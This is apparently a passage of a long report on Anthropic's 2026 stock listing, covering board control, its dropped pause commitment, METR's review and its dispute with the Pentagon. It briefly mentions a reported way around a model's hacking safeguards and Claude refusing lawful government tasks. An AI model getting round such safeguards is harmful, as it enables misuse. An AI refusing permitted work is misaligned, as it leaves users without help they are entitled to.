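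Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This description fits the trust's membership in October, when no member was known mainly for AI safety research. Bernanke has more experience making unpopular decisions under pressure than most safety researchers do. But he would depend on others to tell him whether Anthropic had tested a model properly, and much of that information would come from Anthropic.

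### The seat that decides the majority

The founders and employees can together overrule the trust on one of its four directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. When the trust chooses this "designated" director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

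This rule matters because the trust has a majority of only one seat. If the designated director votes with the founders' three directors, they outvote the trust's other three by four to three.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but she can serve because the exchange exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's voting power.

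Many employees joined Anthropic because of its interest in safety, and they could use their vote to stop the founders from protecting a director who neglected it. But many also own shares that could lose value if the company held back a model, which might lead them to vote the other way. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

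Suppose Anthropic's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Dario Amodei could decide to hold the model back, and only the board could overrule or replace him. If he wants to release it, company policy requires him to tell the board and the trust first.

The board could then try to stop him. It has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust had also elected. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it is not known to have explicit power to halt a release. Frazier had seen no rule in the prospectus that left such decisions to the board, though a company's board can normally instruct its chief executive.

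If all seven directors vote and the trust's four stay together, they can block the release by four votes to three. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote could be

3 to block, 3 to release

and Amodei would win if he still has the tie-breaking vote that he had before the listing. So leaving a seat empty, as the trust did for months in 2026, could cost it the decision.

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to withhold the model, but they can try to change the board. If one of their directors supports the release, the trustees can replace that person on their own authority, unless the person holds the designated seat. In that case the nominating committee could refuse, and the employees would vote on the matter. Even if the trust won, the model might already have reached users by the time the vote ended.

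Reversing a block would be harder. The founders cannot dismiss a director the trust has elected, and their 50.1% of the general vote does not help them in those elections. They would have to persuade one of the four to change sides, or wait for the designated seat to become vacant and oppose the trust's next choice.

They might also try to end the trust. If the supermajority provision survived the listing and counts votes as a general shareholder vote does, neither outside investors nor the founders could use it alone, but the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes. The listing may therefore have protected the trust from outside investors while making it more dependent on the founders' restraint.

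There is no public record of the trust's directors outvoting the founders over a release. Anthropic has held models back, notably Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited group because of the model's hacking abilities. Holding models back was costly, but the executives chose to do it themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone else could have made them.

### What happens when founders leave

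Founders lose their membership of the company that holds the Class F share if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for misconduct or a similar cause. Successors can take their places. The share lapses if membership stays below three for 90 days. Until then, a much smaller group could cast the same 50.1% of votes, and if only three members were left, two would be enough to decide how to cast them.

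After the founders' share lapses, ordinary shareholders will choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer cannot replace everyone at once. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards.

Founder control therefore helps the safety mission only while the founders still want to restrict their own company, as was true of Hassabis at Google. The trust is supposed to protect the mission if they change their minds, but it has the least power while they are still at the company.

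### The suppliers' shares and contracts

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, not counting some extra shares that the banks sold. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. So do the seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners.

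Anthropic's suppliers have powers under their contracts that their shares do not give them. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion of financing under certain conditions, and provided half of it by buying $10 billion in shares. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner notes that having these rights is not evidence that the suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

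Anthropic is less exposed to any one supplier than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023, because it buys from several that compete with one another. But it has also promised them a great deal of money. It owes about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A three-month pause would come with bills of roughly

$70.7 billion / 4 = $17.7 billion

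which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause in training, and Anthropic has plenty of cash. It had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. It could afford to stop for a while, but the computers it had ordered would cost nearly as much idle as in use.

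### The promise to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on biosafety levels like those in the NIH's rules for gene splicing. More dangerous models needed stricter security and safeguards. If Anthropic could not put these in place in time, it would pause training more powerful models until it could.

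This was a stronger commitment than a promise to be careful, because it set conditions in advance. But Anthropic wrote its own policy, tested its own models and could amend the policy by a board vote, whereas the NIH enforced its rules on laboratories that depended on its money. Anthropic's board had to consult the trust before amending the policy, but did not need its approval.

Six days after Anthropic published the policy, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion. On 12 February 2026, investors put in another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It would still set out the precautions it thought the whole industry should take and publish regular reports on its models' risks.

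Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had hoped governments would by then require similar precautions from everyone, but they had not.

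The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and OpenAI and Google were already ahead of it or close to it. A commitment to pause is most useful when others are still racing, so dropping it because they are racing removes most of its value. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack and cancelled a model, yet remained one of the leading laboratories, which weakens the claim that a company cannot stop alone. Those interruptions were brief, though, and Anthropic's original promise could have required a much longer one.

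The policy change was a poor test of the trust because the trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board in February, and the trustees had only a right to be consulted. Nobody has published what the trustees advised.

### A call to slow down together

By September 2026 Amodei was publicly supporting an industry-wide slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement.

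Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out "Pacing the Frontier", the plan for a slowdown, unless the rest of the industry takes part. The only part of the plan Anthropic would accept on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic says its earlier promise was pointless because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. A joint slowdown would solve that problem. But Anthropic gives up nothing until its competitors agree, so its call for one is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety. Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939 depended on other laboratories in the same way.

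### METR checks the risk report

METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, got access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

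The finding matters because Anthropic had replaced a promise to stop with a promise to inform people, which protects the public only if the information is accurate. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and measurable results, so it may not apply to all of AI research. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That risk is real, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

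Five days later, in an amended filing for the listing, Anthropic announced that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Anthropic did not withdraw the listing or announce a pause, and its shares began trading on 19 November. METR had enough access to correct the company's account publicly, but it could not control what the company did next.

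### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and also cited the company's decision to drop unilateral pauses. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

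Anthropic's prospectus supports the first accusation. Mowshowitz finds that the company's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to competitors if this fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Lawyers write a prospectus to avoid lawsuits from investors, so it is a poor guide to a company's moral commitments. But Anthropic's investors now have a written plan that depends on self-improving AI, and they will expect the company to carry it out.

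The number of signatures is harder to interpret because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The second group may have objected more to Anthropic's warnings than to its speed. The statement also doesn't establish that other companies are safer. Anthropic's defenders can point to METR's access, the restricted release of Mythos Preview, and the company's refusal to drop limits on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon.

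### Did investors change the policy, or did the founders?

Investors did not have the votes to force Anthropic to drop the pause. They elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, while Amazon and Google had no vote. The company had also just raised $30 billion, so unlike ALZA in 1978, it was not desperate for money.

Investors can influence a decision without taking part in it. Founders who expect to raise tens of billions of dollars more can predict that investors will pay less for a company that might stop training. The policy changed less than two weeks after the investment, which is consistent with this kind of influence. But a policy revision takes longer than that to prepare, and the rapid progress of AI may have caused both events by attracting investors and making the founders more worried about falling behind.

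The founders' explanation is plausible on its own terms. They had always argued that a careful company should be among the leaders, and a promise that could remove Anthropic from the lead sits awkwardly with that belief. Changing it may have been a sincere attempt to make the policy fit their strategy. They also had a financial reason to reach the same conclusion. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth

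240 million × $83 = $19.9 billion

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Planning such large donations can also be a reason to want a higher share price, as it is for foundations that own companies.

Anthropic's other decisions give mixed evidence of investors' influence. It told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which might have sold well, so that it could use its computers for research and safety. That choice also saved computing power for its main products. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, at about the time it gave up the pause, is stronger evidence that it would accept losses. Investors' interests therefore did not determine everything the company did. But the military limits affected one customer, whereas the pause threatened the growth of the whole business.

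The public evidence doesn't show whether the policy came from a change of mind or from pressure that the founders anticipated, because either would have produced the same policy at the same time. Drafts of the policy from before the February funding round, the board's minutes and the Investors' Rights Agreement would help. The agreement was still secret in early October, and loops thinks it probably gave Razavi some additional powers.

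## Governments as customers and would-be owners of AI research, 2025–2026

Anthropic's special shares limit what investors can do, but they gave it no protection against the US Defense Department, a customer that owned no part of the company. In February 2026 the department gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its models. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to stop all military contractors from doing business with the company.

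### How a government gains control without buying a laboratory

| Method | Decisions it can move | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Permitted uses | The Pentagon requires "any lawful use" in its AI contracts |
| Exclusion from contracts | Permitted uses, by threatening the laboratory's other sales | Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| Emergency production powers | Whether a laboratory may refuse an order, and whose order comes first | Hegseth threatened to use them against Anthropic |
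| Security classification | Publication, hiring, and who can see how a model is used | Google cannot see what the military does with its models on classified networks |
| Export rules | Release, and which employees may work on a model | Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 |
| Equity stakes | Sale of the company and, with special shares, other major decisions | The US government holds shares in Intel and U.S. Steel |

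The main emergency law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could also use it to force an AI company to drop limits from a contract or retrain a model.

Classification gives a government control over people as well as documents. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support secret projects. A government can also withdraw a clearance, as the United States did with Oppenheimer's in 1954.

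Export rules can stop a release within hours. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic staff. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In this case the government wanted more caution than Anthropic thought necessary, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits.

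A government can also buy shares, though the size of its stake is a poor guide to its power. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. That share is worth much less than the Intel stake but gives the government more control, because it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

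### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use already allowed more than Anthropic's commercial terms, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

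In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

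Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

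Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced the federal ban the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, and allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic answered that punishment would not change its position on either limit.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

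### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. Its supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic showed that it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The government did not dispute this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic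 for criticising them in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI policy.

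Lin's account of the motive fits the evidence better. The military had worked with the same two limits for about two years, and both announcements attacked the company's ideology. She also noted that when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court is more convincing on a narrower point, that a military has good reason to avoid software that may refuse a lawful task. That concern justifies choosing another supplier, but not the wider boycott that Hegseth announced. The designation upheld in September is narrower than that boycott and mainly keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them.

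On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recorded the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

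### What the refusal cost, and whether the limits held

The lost contract was small. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and at the rate of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 that comes to

$100 million / ($16.8 billion × 4) = 0.15%

of annual revenue. The boycott of contractors was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could remove 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

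Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. When Anthropic refused in February, it could not have known that a judge would step in a month later, so its decision is strong evidence that it would risk billions of dollars to keep these two limits.

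Anthropic never agreed to remove the limits, but it could not check whether the military obeyed them, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its refusal also did not stop the military from getting AI without those limits. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency was starting to use its Mythos model.

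### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work on the night of 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against letting AI make certain high-stakes decisions alone. But it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

| Question | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
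| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | At first, compliance with existing law; a few days later, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Means of checking | None beyond the contract | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff involved |

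Critics of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon focused on its references to existing rules. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to follow it rules out little. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so that the Pentagon could not weaken the limits by rewriting its policy. Critics doubted that the published extracts achieved this. They also objected to the word "intentionally", because an agency can collect a lot of information about Americans while looking for something else.

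Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. Anthropic later published his apology for the message's tone, which noted that even OpenAI had called its own announcement confusing. Altman admitted that the deal had looked rushed and opportunistic. The surveillance amendment improved the deal, and OpenAI's control of the software gives it a way to notice misuse that Anthropic lacked. But the wording leaves the Pentagon much more room to decide what is allowed.

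Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She thought the company should have deliberated more about surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation, and that it had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. Her resignation did not change the deal.

Outsiders still know little about such contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on military records about four AI companies, records The Intercept obtained only by suing.

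### May a supplier set limits for an elected government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Katsas made a similar point more calmly, writing that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. The argument is strongest once an army depends on a product. Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to a limit, which would be unworkable in combat. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military cannot do without.

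A supplier that refuses a sale does not stop a government from acting. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the beginning, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. In 2026, more than one company could provide the technology. If only one could, its refusal would come closer to deciding policy, and the case for overriding it would be stronger.

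Limiting AI to "lawful" uses also gives voters less control than it seems to. The executive branch interprets much of surveillance law and writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. If elected representatives should decide, Congress could set limits that bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until it does, companies' right to refuse is almost worthless if the government punishes them for using it.

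### The safety institutes get new names

A government has more direct control over research bodies it owns. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it in 2025.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team to study criminal uses of AI. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Its work changed much less than its new name suggested. It continued to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme of research on keeping AI under human control.

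The American institute changed more. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March officials removed references to AI safety and fairness from their instructions to outside research partners and added the goal of reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and also told it to examine foreign models and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. In September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

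The American institute had been small from the start, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. Neither institute gained the power to block a release when it was renamed. Their governments could redirect both as easily as Meta redirected FAIR, because public ownership had not given the researchers an independent right to choose what to study.

### Public ownership of a laboratory

Supporters of public ownership want governments to control the most advanced AI because private owners profit from speed, while the public bears much of the risk. A public laboratory could pause without frightening investors and protect its models with military security, and voters could remove the people in charge. The public would hold what Hart calls the residual control rights.

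Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the government might gain control of it at a steep discount. He notes that the Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simple example, taking all of a company's 100 million shares, worth $2 each, costs $200 million.

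The government could try to take control of Anthropic by seizing its Class T and Class F shares. Together these shares elect all seven directors but carry no claim on profits, so a court might value them at far less than the company. Ordinary shareholders would probably demand compensation too if the seizure made their own shares less valuable. The president would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

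The first argument against public ownership is that it would concentrate power. If a government owned the laboratory, the same officials could control the army, the most capable AI and the secrecy rules that determine who hears about abuses. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than its supplier did, and Hegseth could have ordered a state laboratory to loosen them. The Army's treatment of the physicists' petition in 1945 suggests that the laboratory's researchers might be able to do little about such an order.

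Public ownership might not slow development. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A government racing another country has reasons to accept risk, and voters cannot judge secret work. The strongest argument for public ownership therefore holds only if the government wants to be careful and independent overseers can see what it is doing.

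### An international laboratory

Some proposals would have several countries run a joint laboratory so that no single government holds this power. Many take CERN, the European physics centre founded in 1954, as their model. Its member countries share the costs, and it publishes its results and does no military research. A joint AI laboratory could adopt safety limits that no single member could lift, and if the leading countries all joined, they would have less reason to race each other.

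CERN's members give up little by sharing, however, because particle physics has few immediate military or commercial uses. The closer precedent for AI is the 1946 American plan for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear plants. The United States would have given up its bombs only after inspections and controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Countries with leading AI companies would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. They would also need a way to find secret data centres and an agreement on who could use the laboratory's models.
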